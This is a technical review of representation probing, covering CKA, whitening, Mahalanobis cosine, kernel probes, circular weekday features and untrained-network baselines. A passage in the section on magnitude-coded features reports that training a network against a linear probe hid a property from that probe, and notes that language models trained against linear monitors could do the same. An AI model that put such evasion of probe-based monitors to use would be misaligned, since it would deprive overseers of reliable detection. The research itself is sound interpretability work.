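Training raised every score, and BERT's scores peaked somewhere between layers 15 and 22 of 24. But the controls account for much of the correlation. Word counts don't encode word order, yet they reach 0.50 under RSA-regress, probably because sentence length and common function words carry a good deal of information about the shape of a tree. For InferSent, training added only 0.06 to the RSA score at λ = 0.5.

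The tree kernel is useful because an ordinary regression cannot take a tree as its target. The similarities between activations are less essential. Chrupała and Alishahi measured them by cosine in the arithmetic experiments, so a linear probe on activations scaled to length 1 could have predicted the same tree similarities.

RSA and probes also gave different results for the same networks. In the network that rewrote expressions, a linear regression predicted tree depth with a correlation of 0.97, but the RSA score for depth was 0.64. Chrupała and Alishahi explain that RSA compares the representation as a whole, so everything else the network encodes lowers the score for any one property.

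### CKA as an average over linear probes

Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, made the relation between CKA and probes exact. Let t be a target with one value for each of N inputs, and let H be a network's centred activations. They choose the weights w that maximise

(1/N) t·Hw − (b/2)‖w‖²,

which rewards scores that line up with the target and penalises large weights. The solution is w = Hᵀt/(Nb), so the scores are

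Hw = HHᵀt/(Nb) = Kt/(Nb).

The optimal readout is therefore proportional to the Gram matrix times the target. To compare two networks on this task, Harvey and colleagues take the inner product of the two networks' readouts, which is proportional to tᵀKLt, and average it over many random targets. If the target values have variance 1 and are uncorrelated between inputs, the average is proportional to the sum of the products of matching entries in K and L. Dividing by the size of each network's readouts gives linear CKA.

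In the example with networks A and B, both readouts recover x₁ and agree completely. For x₂, network B's readout is zero, and for y, network A's is zero. The CKA of 0.5 combines full agreement on one task with none on the other two.

An average like this can be high even when two networks differ greatly on the task of interest. Suppose one network stores 100 uncorrelated properties with equal variance, and another stores 99 of them. Their CKA is 99/√(100 · 99), or 0.995. If the missing property is whether a statement is true, a linear probe for truth would be perfect on the first network and no better than guessing on the second.

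Harvey and colleagues also derive the best and worst agreement over all tasks from the largest and smallest eigenvalues of (KL + LK)/2. With more inputs than neurons, there are targets that no linear readout can fit, so the smallest eigenvalue is never above zero. For testing specific hypotheses, they suggest comparing the readouts for a task chosen in advance, which is more informative than the worst case.

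The result rests on two other assumptions that limit what we can infer from CKA about ordinary probes. The first is that targets are uncorrelated, like random labels, so two nearly identical photographs are no more likely to share a value than two unrelated ones. Harvey and colleagues sketch a version in which similar inputs tend to have similar targets. The second is the penalty b‖w‖², which produces a readout that, unlike least squares, doesn't correct for the variance of each direction. For a yes-or-no label with classes of equal size, w points from one class mean to the other.

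### A clear property in a quiet direction

Take activations of the form h = (10z, y), where z is standard normal noise, drawn afresh for each input, and y is 1 or −1 with equal probability. A linear probe with w = (0, 1) reads y exactly. The similarity between two inputs is

h·h′ = 100zz′ + yy′.

The first term has a standard deviation of 100, and the second is always 1 or −1. In about 52% of pairs, the sign of the similarity matches whether the two inputs share a label. Over many inputs, the correlation between h·h′ and yy′ is 0.01, and so is the CKA between the activations and the label.

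Now compare this network with one that stores only 10z and has no information about y. Their CKA is 0.99995.

The readout behind CKA has the same problem. With 100 training inputs, chance correlations between z and y typically give the noise coordinate a weight of about 1 or −1, as large as the weight on y. The score is then roughly ±10z + y, which has the right sign for 54% of new inputs. Least squares with no constant finds w = (0, 1) from two inputs. A trained probe on K can recover y too, because K and H have the same column space. The property is missed only when someone compares K as a whole or penalises the probe in a way that favours high-variance directions.

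Kornblith and colleagues wanted a measure that gives more weight to high-variance directions. They observed that networks trained from different starting points have similar large principal components, and that gradient descent learns along such directions first. This weighting is reasonable for testing whether two layers are broadly alike, but it suits a probing study poorly because the property of interest may account for very little of the variance.

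### Whitening

*Whitening* rescales activations so that every direction has variance 1 and no two directions are correlated. It replaces H with HC^(−1/2), where C is the covariance matrix. In the example, h becomes (z, y), and the CKA with the label rises from 0.01 to 0.71. In Harvey and colleagues' framework, whitening corresponds to penalising the size of the scores instead of the weights. It also turns CKA into a form of *canonical correlation analysis*, an older method that finds the most correlated directions in two datasets.

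Whitening amplifies every low-variance direction, including those that contain only noise, so the similarities can still be nearly useless for finding the label. If an activation has 4,096 directions and one of them is the label, whitening makes them all contribute equally to the similarities, and the CKA with the label is 1/√4,096, or about 0.016.

Kornblith and colleagues prove that a similarity measure unaffected by any invertible linear transformation can't distinguish between representations that have at least as many independent directions as there are inputs. For example, with 2,000 sentences and 4,096 neurons, full whitening would make every pair of inputs equally similar in almost any network.

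Researchers therefore usually add a constant to the covariance before inverting it. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) does this to compare two directions at each layer of a language model, using activations from 600 prompts and adding 0.001 to every variance. The whitened cosine between the two directions falls from 0.47 at the first layer to −0.23 at layer 30. But 600 activations can vary in at most 599 directions. If the model has thousands of coordinates, the added constant alone gives every remaining direction a weight of 1,000, so it would be worth checking how much the result depends on the constant.

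### Comparing two probes by their scores

For comparing the weight vectors of two probes, the covariance belongs in the formula without being inverted. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, study the quantity

uᵀΣv / √(uᵀΣu · vᵀΣv),

where u and v are the weights of two probes and Σ is the covariance of the test data. Since uᵀΣv is the covariance between the two probes' scores, the whole expression is the correlation between those scores.

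This is consistent with whitening, although the weighting looks like the opposite. When whitening shrinks the activations along a direction, the probe's weights must stretch by the same factor to keep the scores the same. The Mahalanobis cosine is the ordinary cosine between the stretched weights.

In the noise example, Σ has variances of 100 and 1. The probes (0, 1) and (1, 1) have an ordinary cosine of 0.71 but a Mahalanobis cosine of 0.10. The ordinary cosine overstates how similar their scores are, because the second probe's scores are mostly noise. Its AUROC for y is only 0.56.

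*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that the Mahalanobis cosine predicts how well a truth probe works on a new kind of statement. The researchers compared the old probe with a reference probe trained on the new statements. The Mahalanobis cosine between the two explained 98% of the variation in the old probe's AUROC, against 56% for the ordinary cosine. The data varied mainly along fewer than 100 of 8,192 dimensions, so most of the ordinary cosine came from weights that hardly affected any score.

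Ying and colleagues extended the test to three language models and 24 datasets, covering truthfulness, gender and general language tasks. The Mahalanobis cosine explained at least 93% of the variation in every setting. On the general language tasks, the ordinary cosine explained 6%.

They also explain why the relation is nearly a straight line. Let s be the distance between the two classes' average scores, divided by the standard deviation within a class. If the scores in each class are normally distributed, AUROC is Φ(s/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If a good probe can separate the classes well, the Mahalanobis cosine is close to s/√(4 + s²). Both curves rise steeply near zero and then flatten, so their bends largely cancel when one is plotted against the other. The second probe in the noise example has s = 0.2, and the formulas give an AUROC of 0.56 and a cosine of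 0.10, as before.

The relation weakens when these conditions fail. The explained share drops to 79% with a reference probe that joins the class means, and to 84% in simulated data with very unequal classes. The method also needs labelled examples from the new dataset. Anyone who has those can measure the AUROC directly, so the method is mainly useful for explaining why some probes transfer and others don't.

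### Training an encoder to match a kernel

In *World Modeling Through Spectral Alignment*, Molin, Peng and colleagues (2026) train a network to reproduce target similarities, rather than comparing a finished network's similarities with them. Their system, SpecWM, is a world model, which predicts how a scene will change when a robot acts. An encoder turns each camera image into a vector of 192 numbers, and a second network predicts the next vector from the current one and the robot's action.

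The target similarity of two images is exp(−d/σ), where d is a distance that the researchers choose. They centre this kernel and train the encoder so that the Gram matrix of its vectors matches the centred kernel. When they can compute d for every pair of images, they also keep only the kernel's 128 leading eigenvectors and replace their eigenvalues with the square roots. This partial whitening stops a few strong directions from dominating the loss.

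The paper includes a theorem on when one kernel is better than another for linear probes. Suppose training succeeds perfectly for kernels K₁ and K₂, and let C₁ and C₂ be the two target matrices after dividing each entry by the lengths of the two vectors involved. Then the encoder for K₁ serves every linear probe at least as well as the encoder for K₂ exactly when

col(C₂) ⊆ col(C₁),

where col is the column space, the set of all weighted sums of a matrix's columns. The proof uses the fact that H and HHᵀ have the same column space, which contains every set of scores a linear probe can give. If the second space lies inside the first, the first encoder can supply every score that the second can. If it doesn't, some target is perfectly readable from the second encoder and not from the first.

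In the four-point example, a kernel built from x₁ and x₂ dominates one built from x₁ alone, but a kernel built from x₁ and x₂ and one built from x₁ and y do not dominate each other. The second case is probably more common, because two 128-dimensional spaces will rarely be nested when there are hundreds or thousands of inputs. The theorem applies to unpenalised probes evaluated on the inputs used to fit them. It does not account for the eigenvalues, which affect how many examples a probe needs.

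The experiments measured what linear probes could read on new recordings from a simulated scene with a robot arm, a cube, a drawer, a window and buttons. The state kernel measures distance with the simulator's full record of the scene, the body kernel uses only the robot's own joints and gripper, and the depth kernel uses depth images. The time kernel counts the video frames between two images and compares only images from the same recording. The table gives the share of variance that the probes explained:

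| Quantity | State | Body | Depth | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | 0.96 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.79 |
| Arm | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Drawer | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Window | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Buttons | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.96 |

The body kernel made the arm readable and almost nothing else, as expected from its definition. The depth kernel's failures are more interesting, because a depth image does show the cube. A likely reason is that a small cube covers few pixels and a pressed button hardly changes the depth, so both contribute little to the distance between two images. This would make them quiet directions, like y in the noise example. Molin and colleagues don't test this explanation.

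The time kernel needs no measurements of the scene, yet it made nearly as much information readable as the state kernel did. SpecWM with this kernel also planned better than an earlier world model, succeeding 68%, 77% and 51% of the time on three sets of robot tasks, against 52%, 49% and 29%. But linear probes didn't always recover object positions more accurately from SpecWM than from the earlier model, and Molin and colleagues found that probe scores did not reliably track planning success.

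## Curved and magnitude-coded features in language models

The four-point problem proves that a network could store a property in a form that no linear probe can read, but not that any language model does so. Researchers have looked for two arrangements that a single direction would miss. A label may depend on the size of a projection instead of its sign, or the values of a property may lie along a circle or a curve. Language models do contain circles and curves, but linear probes can read much of the information in them.

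### Two labels on one direction

Suppose four activations have projections of −2, −1, 1 and 2 onto some direction. One label is "yes" when the projection is positive, so a linear probe can read it. A second label is "yes" for −1 and 1 and "no" for −2 and 2. A probe with the linear kernel can't read this label, because the "yes" points lie between the "no" points and no single threshold on the projection separates them. A probe with the squared kernel can, because the squares are 4, 1, 1 and 4, and a threshold of 2.5 separates the 1s from the 4s.

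A 2026 puzzle for people learning AI safety contained a case like this. Its network takes a numerical summary of a short text and predicts eight yes-or-no properties, such as whether the text mentions a food or a country. Linear probes on the second layer's output detected seven of the properties with an AUROC of at least 0.995. For countries, the linear probe scored 0.487, no better than guessing, while a small neural network probe scored 0.987.

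One solver fitted a degree-2 polynomial to the eight leading principal components and then found the direction that mattered most in its quadratic part. The polynomial scored 0.973, and the direction had a cosine of 0.87 with the linear probe's direction for food. The square of the food projection alone predicted countries with an AUROC of 0.976. The sign of the projection therefore indicates whether a text mentions food, and a value near zero indicates that it mentions a country. The two labels were independent, with each of the four combinations making up about a quarter of 1,500 texts. Even the diagonal of the Gram matrix, which holds the squared lengths of the activations, would predict countries with an AUROC of 0.79, because texts that mention a country have shorter activations on average.

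The puzzle asked people to find the property that breaks linearity, so it shows that a small network can represent a property nonlinearly, but not how often language models do. The solver also trained a new network against a linear probe for countries. That network put the "yes" texts in two clumps with the "no" texts between them, and a linear probe scored 0.52 on it while a neural network probe scored 0.97. Developers who train a language model against a linear monitor could get a similar result.

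Some kernel probes can find such a direction without being given it. The method in *Catching rationalization in the act* alternates between fitting a kernel regression and setting its matrix M to the average of ggᵀ, where g is the gradient of the prediction at a training point. If the prediction is (w·h)², the gradient is 2(w·h)w. Averaging ggᵀ instead of g prevents gradients from positive and negative projections from cancelling, so M becomes a multiple of wwᵀ and identifies the direction w.

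### The weekday circle

Now place seven points at equal angles on a circle of radius 1, one for each day of the week. The inner product of two days is the cosine of the angle between them:

| Days apart | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 |

Sunday and Monday also have a similarity of 0.62, so the Gram matrix shows the cyclic order. A researcher could recover this order by moving from each day to its most similar neighbours, without numbering the days beforehand.

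Linear probes can identify each day on the circle. A weight vector that points at Monday gives Monday a score of 1 and every other day at most 0.62, so a threshold of 0.8 picks out Monday. The same method works for the other six days.

A single direction misses the circular arrangement of the days. When a linear probe predicts a number from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday, the least-squares solution explains 66% of the variance. Its predictions from Monday to Sunday are 2.0, 0.8, 1.2, 3.0, 4.8, 5.2 and 4.0, which put Monday between Wednesday and Thursday. Two linear probes, one for the cosine of the day's angle and one for the sine, recover the circle exactly, but the researcher first has to guess that there is a circle.

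Gram matrices can therefore be useful for exploration. An independent researcher built a "Gram lens" for ESM-C 300M, a language model for proteins (chains of amino acids). It centres the activations along one protein, scales them to length 1 and displays their similarities as an image. In long helices, the image has diagonal stripes seven amino acids apart, as the weekday table would if it continued for several weeks. Such patterns suggest hypotheses but can't confirm them, because a protein made of two identical halves would also produce a stripe in a model that had learned nothing and assigned a random vector to each short stretch of amino acids.

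### Interventions on the circle

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found circles in real language models. They used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. They then grouped the dictionary vectors, rather than the activations, by their pairwise cosine similarities. The groups included circles for days of the week and months in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, and for the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2.

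Prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" test whether models use the circles for weekdays and months. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 has both circles but answered only 8 and 10 correctly, so having a circle doesn't show that a model can calculate with it.

The researchers then fitted a circular probe, made up of the two linear probes for cosine and sine, to the five leading principal components of the activation at the day's name. They moved the activation to another day's place on the circle and set everything outside the circle to its average over all prompts. In the early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this changed the models' answers almost as effectively as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day, and it usually worked better than replacing all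 five components. The position on the circle is therefore enough to specify the day in the question, at least at that word and in those layers.

The plane from the dictionary groups also transferred better between layers. When Engels and colleagues fitted an ordinary circular probe at layer 8 of Mistral 7B and used it to intervene at layer 6, the model scored the old and new answers about equally on average. When they used the plane from the dictionary groups instead, the new answer scored clearly higher.

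Engels and colleagues agree that the circle is linear in the sense that it lies in a two-dimensional subspace. Their title rejects only the stronger claim that every feature is a single direction.

### Seven states or a continuous ring

If the days of the week lie on a circle, the points between Monday and Tuesday may also have meaning. Engels and colleagues found some support for this in Mistral 7B, where "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday.

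Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested the idea further, mainly on Llama-3.1-8B. They averaged the activations for each day of the week and confirmed that the shortest closed route through the seven averages visits the days in calendar order. A random arrangement would pass this check one time in 360. The check uses only distances, which can be computed from a Gram matrix.

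But positions between days on the circle don't seem to encode the time of day, which the model evidently stores separately. Mentioning a clock time moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, about as far as phrases such as "very rainy" did, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. When Gupta and colleagues pushed the activation halfway to the next day, the model's predicted hour changed by about a minute. A push of the same size along a direction outside the circle's plane, taken from the difference between "late" and "early", changed it by one to two hours.

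Moving an activation steadily around the circle at layer 2 changed the model's output in steps, with little change near each day and rapid change between days. Earlier work cited by Gupta and colleagues had found smooth changes, but it intervened at layer 28, close to the output. The evidence for separate states is still limited because it comes only from days of the week, which have just seven values in ordinary language, and colours or dates might behave differently.

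Prompts that were uncertain between two days, such as "Sometimes on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", produced activations 21–27% closer to the centre than prompts that committed to one day, while the angle stayed close to one of the days. The angle gives the day and the distance from the centre gives the confidence, so confidence is a possible magnitude-coded property in a real language model. Within the plane, no linear probe could read confidence equally well for all seven days, because any direction that rises with confidence for one day falls for the days on the opposite side of the circle. The model may also store confidence elsewhere in a form that a linear probe can read. In the GPT-2 groups that Engels and colleagues examined, the radius of the circle varied with position along a third direction, so the points formed a cone.

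The circle is harder to see in natural text. In about 33,000 excerpts from web pages, activations for the same day were scattered by 0.65 of the circle's radius, while neighbouring days were only 0.90 of the radius apart. Gupta and colleagues replaced the day in each excerpt with each of the other six and subtracted the average activation of the seven versions, which reduced the scatter to 0.23 of the radius. Most of the scatter had come from the preceding text, which shifts all seven days together. A Gram matrix of raw activations would mix this shift with the similarities between days.

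### Similarity and distance along a curve

Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, offer a theory of what similarity means when a property such as a date or colour lies along a curve. They treat the property as a set of values with a distance d between them, and make two assumptions:

1. Each value corresponds to exactly one direction of the activation, and a small change in the value makes a small change in the direction.
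2. For nearby values, cosine similarity depends only on their distance and falls as it grows. In symbols, the similarity is g(d²), where g has a negative slope at zero.

For two vectors of length 1, the squared distance is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity. When the distance d between two values is small, the cosine similarity g(d²) of their vectors is about 1 + g′(0)d², so the distance between the vectors is about √(−2g′(0))·d. Adding up many small steps gives the main theorem, that the length of the curve between two values is √(−2g′(0)) times the length of the corresponding path through the values. For example, if time ran continuously around the weekday circle, this factor would be 2π/7 per day, and a week would cover the full 2π.

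The theorem is about distance along the curve, which the similarity of two distant points does not give directly. On the weekday circle, days one and three steps apart have straight-line distances of 0.87 and 1.95, a ratio of 2.2, while the ratio of their distances along the circle is 3. The theorem also requires a continuous path of values, so it would not apply to weekdays if they form seven separate states.

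Modell and colleagues tested the theory on colours and dates in OpenAI's text-embedding-large-3, and on the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2. They estimated distance along the curve by linking each point to its nearest neighbours and measuring the shortest route through the links. For dates, this distance had a correlation of 0.97 with the number of days between them, treating the year as a loop, but the evidence for colours was weak.

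The years lay in almost perfect order, but the distances between them didn't match the gaps in calendar years. The correlation rose to 0.99 when the researchers used the scale log(2019 − year), where 2019 is the year GPT-2 was released. On this scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is almost six times as large as the step from 1900 to 1901. A model trained on recent text plausibly distinguishes recent years more finely. But the researchers chose this scale after the plain calendar scale had failed, which makes the 0.99 less impressive.

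Another limitation is that the colours and dates fitted the theory only after the researchers had reduced the embeddings to a few principal components, and the discarded components often had clear structure too. Two of the three tests used an embedding model, whose outputs people routinely compare by cosine similarity, so the activations inside an ordinary language model may fit the theory less well.

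### How curves help linear probes

Modell and colleagues suggest that networks bend their features so that later layers can read more from them with linear operations. If an activation stores a number p along a straight line, a linear probe can read only p, up to scaling and a constant. If it stores the point (p, p²), a linear probe can read any quadratic function of p. The projections −2, −1, 1 and 2 then become (−2, 4), (−1, 1), (1, 1) and (2, 4), so linear probes can read both the sign and the size, which they cannot read when magnitude is coded along a straight line.

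Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, found that Llama 2-7b does make many functions of a property linearly readable. The method searches for functions f of the label z that a linear probe can predict well from the activation x, by minimising

Σ(f(zᵢ) − w·xᵢ − b)²,

with penalties on large weights and on sharply bending functions. It also requires f to have a fixed variance, so that it can't simply be zero, and each new function to be uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The probe remains linear in the activation, and only the target is nonlinear.

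For 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020, the method found functions that roughly picked out individual decades. Linear probes at layer 16 explained between 34% and 44% of these functions' variance on held-out works. For 17,381 places in the United States, many of the functions picked out single states. A researcher who probed only for year, latitude and longitude would have missed these functions because of the choice of targets, not because the probe was linear.

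Modell also asked the model for a work's release date while adding vectors from the time curve to the activation at the end of the work's title. This made years near the chosen target more likely. The effect peaked at layers 8 and 14 and was gone by layer 20, which suggests that the model uses the curve in its earlier layers.

Curvature can also limit a linear probe. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, point out that two classes on a sphere of radius 1 can be at most 2 apart in a straight line, however far apart they are along the surface. With noise of standard deviation 1 along that line, a linear probe can reach an AUROC of at most 0.92. But this limit didn't seem to constrain linear probes for demographic bias in six language models. Replacing them with RBF-kernel probes usually lowered the AUROC, with a median change of −0.068 over 72 settings.

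A linear probe may also score poorly because most inputs don't contain the answer. In their theoretical model, if only 30% of the texts contain any demographic information, no probe can have an AUROC above 0.755, even if the two groups are perfectly separate in those texts.

### Polynomial probes on current models

In *Beyond Linear Probes*, Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025) compared linear and polynomial probes for detecting harmful prompts. They used WildGuardMix, which has about 87,000 training prompts and 1,700 test prompts, and averaged each prompt's activations over its tokens. Their polynomial probe starts with a trained linear probe and adds terms of degrees 2 to 5. Each degree k contributes a weighted sum of 64 terms of the form (u·z)ᵏ, where z is the averaged activation and u is a learned direction. The full probe has about 257 times as many weights as the linear one.

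The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of harmful prompts that a probe flags with the share of its flags that are correct. The gains are those of the polynomial probe over the linear one, in points:

| Model | Linear, test | Polynomial, test | Gain, validation | Gain, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 88.03 | 88.86 | 0.51 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-30B | 85.53 | 85.57 | 1.85 | 0.04 |
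| gpt-oss-20b | 86.70 | 88.05 | 0.76 | 1.35 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 83.24 | 84.48 | 2.08 | 1.24 |

The polynomial probe beat the linear one on all four models, but never by more than 1.35 points on the test set. All the probes scored 9 to 13 points lower on the test prompts than on the validation prompts, which came from the training data. This drop is far larger than any gain from the polynomial terms. For Qwen3-30B, the gain almost vanished on the test prompts, and a neural network of similar size did slightly worse than the linear probe.

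The added terms may still be worth computing, since Oldfield and colleagues can restrict them to prompts for which the linear probe's score is ambiguous. They also report gains of up to 10% on some models for particular categories of harm. The extra signal seems to be spread across many pairs of neurons. For a prompt asking how to make a nuclear bomb, the degree-2 probe on Gemma gave a score of 18.11, and the pairs with the largest positive effects added only about 0.005 each.

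The gains are much larger when the label is a product. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, tested whether probes could tell if a subject and a verb agree in number, using three small Pythia language models. They first trained 30 linear probes for grammatical properties and applied them to both words, which gave 60 scores for each pair. A second probe then combined these scores. On the largest model, Pythia-410m, a linear combination had an AUROC of 0.755, and adding one product of two weighted sums of the scores raised it to 0.955. The gain was at least 16.8 points on each of the three models.

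This is the same four-point problem, with singular and plural in place of −1 and 1. If the four pairings were equally common, a linear combination of the two words' number scores would have an AUROC of about 0.5. Its actual AUROC is 0.755, probably because some pairings are more common than others or because of other clues.

Adding more products did not help. A full quadratic probe on the 60 scores, with 1,891 weights, overfitted and scored 0.872 on Pythia-410m. Probes on the raw activations, including one that multiplied the two words' activations together, did 20 to 32 points worse than the single-product probe. That probe had a large advantage because its 30 linear probes had already found the grammatical directions.

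Lee and Kondor also give a reason to prefer polynomials to other nonlinear probes. Two networks with identical outputs can have final-layer activations that differ by an invertible linear map and a shift. They argue that a good family of probes should be able to give the same scores after such a change. They prove that among families built from finitely many continuous features, only the polynomials up to some fixed degree have this property. The argument is strongest for the final layer, because the activations of earlier layers can differ in more complicated ways.

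Other studies found that nonlinear probes do better, but it is often unclear why. In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026), a small neural network beat every linear probe at every layer of three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, on questions from the TriviaQA dataset. The paper warns that such gains can arise when a linear classifier uses a poor estimate of the covariance. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (2026) switched to RBF-kernel classifiers because linear ones did poorly in later layers, and took the kernel classifiers' success as confirmation that the information there is nonlinear. But an untuned penalty could also have made the linear classifiers do poorly. Gao and colleagues' carefully tuned linear probes almost matched a kernel method across six models.

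### Probes on shifted data

A nonlinear probe that performs best on familiar data may not do so on a new dataset. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) compared several designs of probes that estimate a language model's uncertainty. Most were about equally robust to changes in the data, and more complex designs gave no substantial advantage. Linear probes were sometimes much less robust, depending on the training procedure.

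*Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) tested probes that predict the language level of learners' essays. On essays from new collections, the linear probe on Qwen3-4B often predicted levels outside the scale after about layer 25. The paper suggests that the model switches from a linear to a nonlinear representation there. A simpler possibility is that the new essays shift all the activations in some direction, which would move every linear prediction by the same amount even if the level were still linearly encoded.

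Such a shift can damage a magnitude code more than a sign code. If a new kind of text adds 1 to the projections −2, −1, 1 and 2, they become −1, 0, 2 and 3. A linear probe for the original sign still ranks the points correctly and needs only a new threshold. But the squares are now 1, 0, 4 and 9, and no threshold on them separates the points that started at −1 and 1 from those that started at −2 and 2.

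## Probes on untrained networks and random labels

A probe can score well on a network that has learned nothing. A layer with random weights is a random feature map, so a linear probe on it approximates a kernel method applied to the input. The probe's accuracy may reflect what the input already contains and what random features make readable. To attribute a property to training, a researcher has to show that a probe on the trained network does better than one on the untrained network.

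### The kernel of a random layer

Bietti and Bach (2020), in *Deep Equals Shallow for ReLU Networks in Kernel Regimes*, describe a wide layer of neurons that each compute ReLU(w·x), where the entries of w are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. If only the output weights learn, with a penalty on their size, the result approximates kernel ridge regression, as it does with random Fourier features. A linear probe on an untrained layer is exactly such a set of output weights. With the usual scaling, the kernel is

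k(x, x′) = ‖x‖ · ‖x′‖ · [u(π − arccos u) + √(1 − u²)] / π,

where u is the cosine of the angle between x and x′. For vectors of length 1, the similarity is 1 if they point the same way, 0.32 if they are perpendicular and 0 if they are opposite.

The four points whose label y is the product of their coordinates all have length √2. Each has a similarity of 2 to itself, 0.64 to the neighbouring corners and 0 to the opposite corner, so

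Ky = (2 − 0.64 − 0.64 + 0)y ≈ 0.73y.

A linear probe can decode y from a wide random layer but not from the points themselves. So when a property is linearly decodable from a network's first layer but not from its input, random weights alone could explain the difference.

A linear probe can't read every label from a random layer. Since ReLU(u) = u/2 + |u|/2, a neuron without a bias computes a linear function plus one that has the same value at x and −x. Suppose the label is the product of three coordinates, each 1 or −1. This label changes sign between x and −x, so a probe could only match it if the linear part alone had the right signs. No linear function does, so the probe fails however wide the layer is. Random biases or a second random layer remove this limit. Otherwise, extra random layers add little. Bietti and Bach prove that for inputs spread evenly over a sphere, the eigenvalues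 of deep and shallow ReLU kernels fall off at the same rate.

### Early tests on language models

Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, probed LSTMs, the recurrent networks that most language models used before transformers. The probes predicted each word's part of speech and its supertag, one of 1,327 finer labels for how a word combines with its neighbours. With probes trained on all the labelled data, an untrained LSTM scored only 3 percentage points below the best trained model on parts of speech and 8 points below it on supertags.

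With 1% of the labelled data, the untrained LSTM fell below every trained model and even below a baseline that gives each word its most common tag. The best trained model lost only 2 points on parts of speech and 9 on supertags.

Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probes, which had 1,000 hidden units, were recognising the neighbouring words and memorising which tags went with them. They tested this by training probes to identify a neighbouring word from a single activation, and probes on the untrained LSTM did better than probes on any trained model. Training the LSTM had made the tags learnable from fewer examples, but this advantage mostly disappeared when the probes were trained on the full dataset.

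### Randomly initialised transformers

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a brain-scanning study in which standard statistics found responses to human emotions in a dead fish. It proposes comparing a trained network with B random copies and computing

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high) / (B + 1).

The paper applies this test to BERT with 100 random copies. Linear probes for whether a film review is positive did much better than guessing at every layer, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the random copies. These results don't prove that training added nothing, and the gap for film reviews did widen in later layers. According to the paper, the other layers do contain part-of-speech information, much of it carried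 over from the token embeddings, the input vectors that represent each token.

A third experiment predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the representations of Pythia-160m, a small language model. The random copies kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the layers above them. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance, and passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained layers did slightly better than the embeddings, and by the final layer they differed from the random copies by about 25 standard deviations. Most of the location information the probe could read was therefore already in the embeddings. Since the embeddings are also learned, this comparison tests the effect of training the later layers, not of training the whole model.

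The paper also suggests randomly rotating the activations as a baseline. That wouldn't work for a ridge or RBF probe, because rotations preserve all inner products and distances, so the score would be exactly the same.

Other recent comparisons vary a good deal:

- *Learning to Read Out* (2026) found that probes for comparing numbers already scored 0.86 to 0.89 before the language model's first training step. The probe could learn a value for each number from its token and do the comparison itself.
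- *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looked for meaningful features in raw activation coordinates. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, random and trained versions scored 0.608 and 0.801 for Qwen 3.5-4B, 0.603 and 0.763 for Gemma 3-4B, and 0.679 and 0.844 for Mistral 7B. It attributes the random scores to similarities between input embeddings that survive random projections.
- *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) studied a signal of memorised text in Pythia-70M. Its average strength was 0.188 in a random copy and 0.323 in the trained model. But the random copy's signal fell from 0.327 after one layer to −0.042 after six, while the trained model's peaked at 0.643 after four and was still 0.241 after six. An average over layers would have hidden most of the difference.

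The clearest negative result comes from *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (A S, Ranasinghe and Tam, 2025), which fitted linear probes to a network that designs molecules. Probes on an untrained network with the same architecture decoded every property essentially as well, with drug-likeness differing by at most 0.005. The paper concludes that the probes relied on the network's architecture and its description of each atom, not on chemistry it had learned.

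*Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) suggests calling information *decodable* if a linear probe can extract it, and *emergent* only if the probe also does better on the trained network than on a randomly initialized one with the same architecture.

### Fitting random labels

An RBF probe adds a further difficulty because its Gram matrix K has full rank, which lets it fit any labels y on distinct training inputs. Baxter (1992), in *The Interpolation Theory of Radial Basis Functions*, treats this as solving Kα = y for the weights α, which gives α = K⁻¹y.

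Bochner's theorem explains why K has full rank. It expresses k(x, x′) as the average of cos(ω·(x − x′)) over random frequencies ω, which gives

αᵀKα = average over ω of |Σ αⱼ exp(iω·xⱼ)|².

This can be zero only if the sum inside is zero at every frequency, since the normal distribution of ω covers them all. Waves that belong to different points can't cancel at every frequency unless all their weights are zero. So αᵀKα is positive for any nonzero α, and K has no zero eigenvalue. *Mean dimension of radial basis functions* (2023) notes that this holds in any number of dimensions.

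A linear probe can't fit every set of labels exactly once there are more inputs than coordinates. With 10,000 tokens from Llama-3-8B and random numerical labels, least squares would fit about 41% of the labels' variance on average, because it has 4,096 weights. An RBF probe would fit all of it, but neither probe could predict random labels for new tokens.

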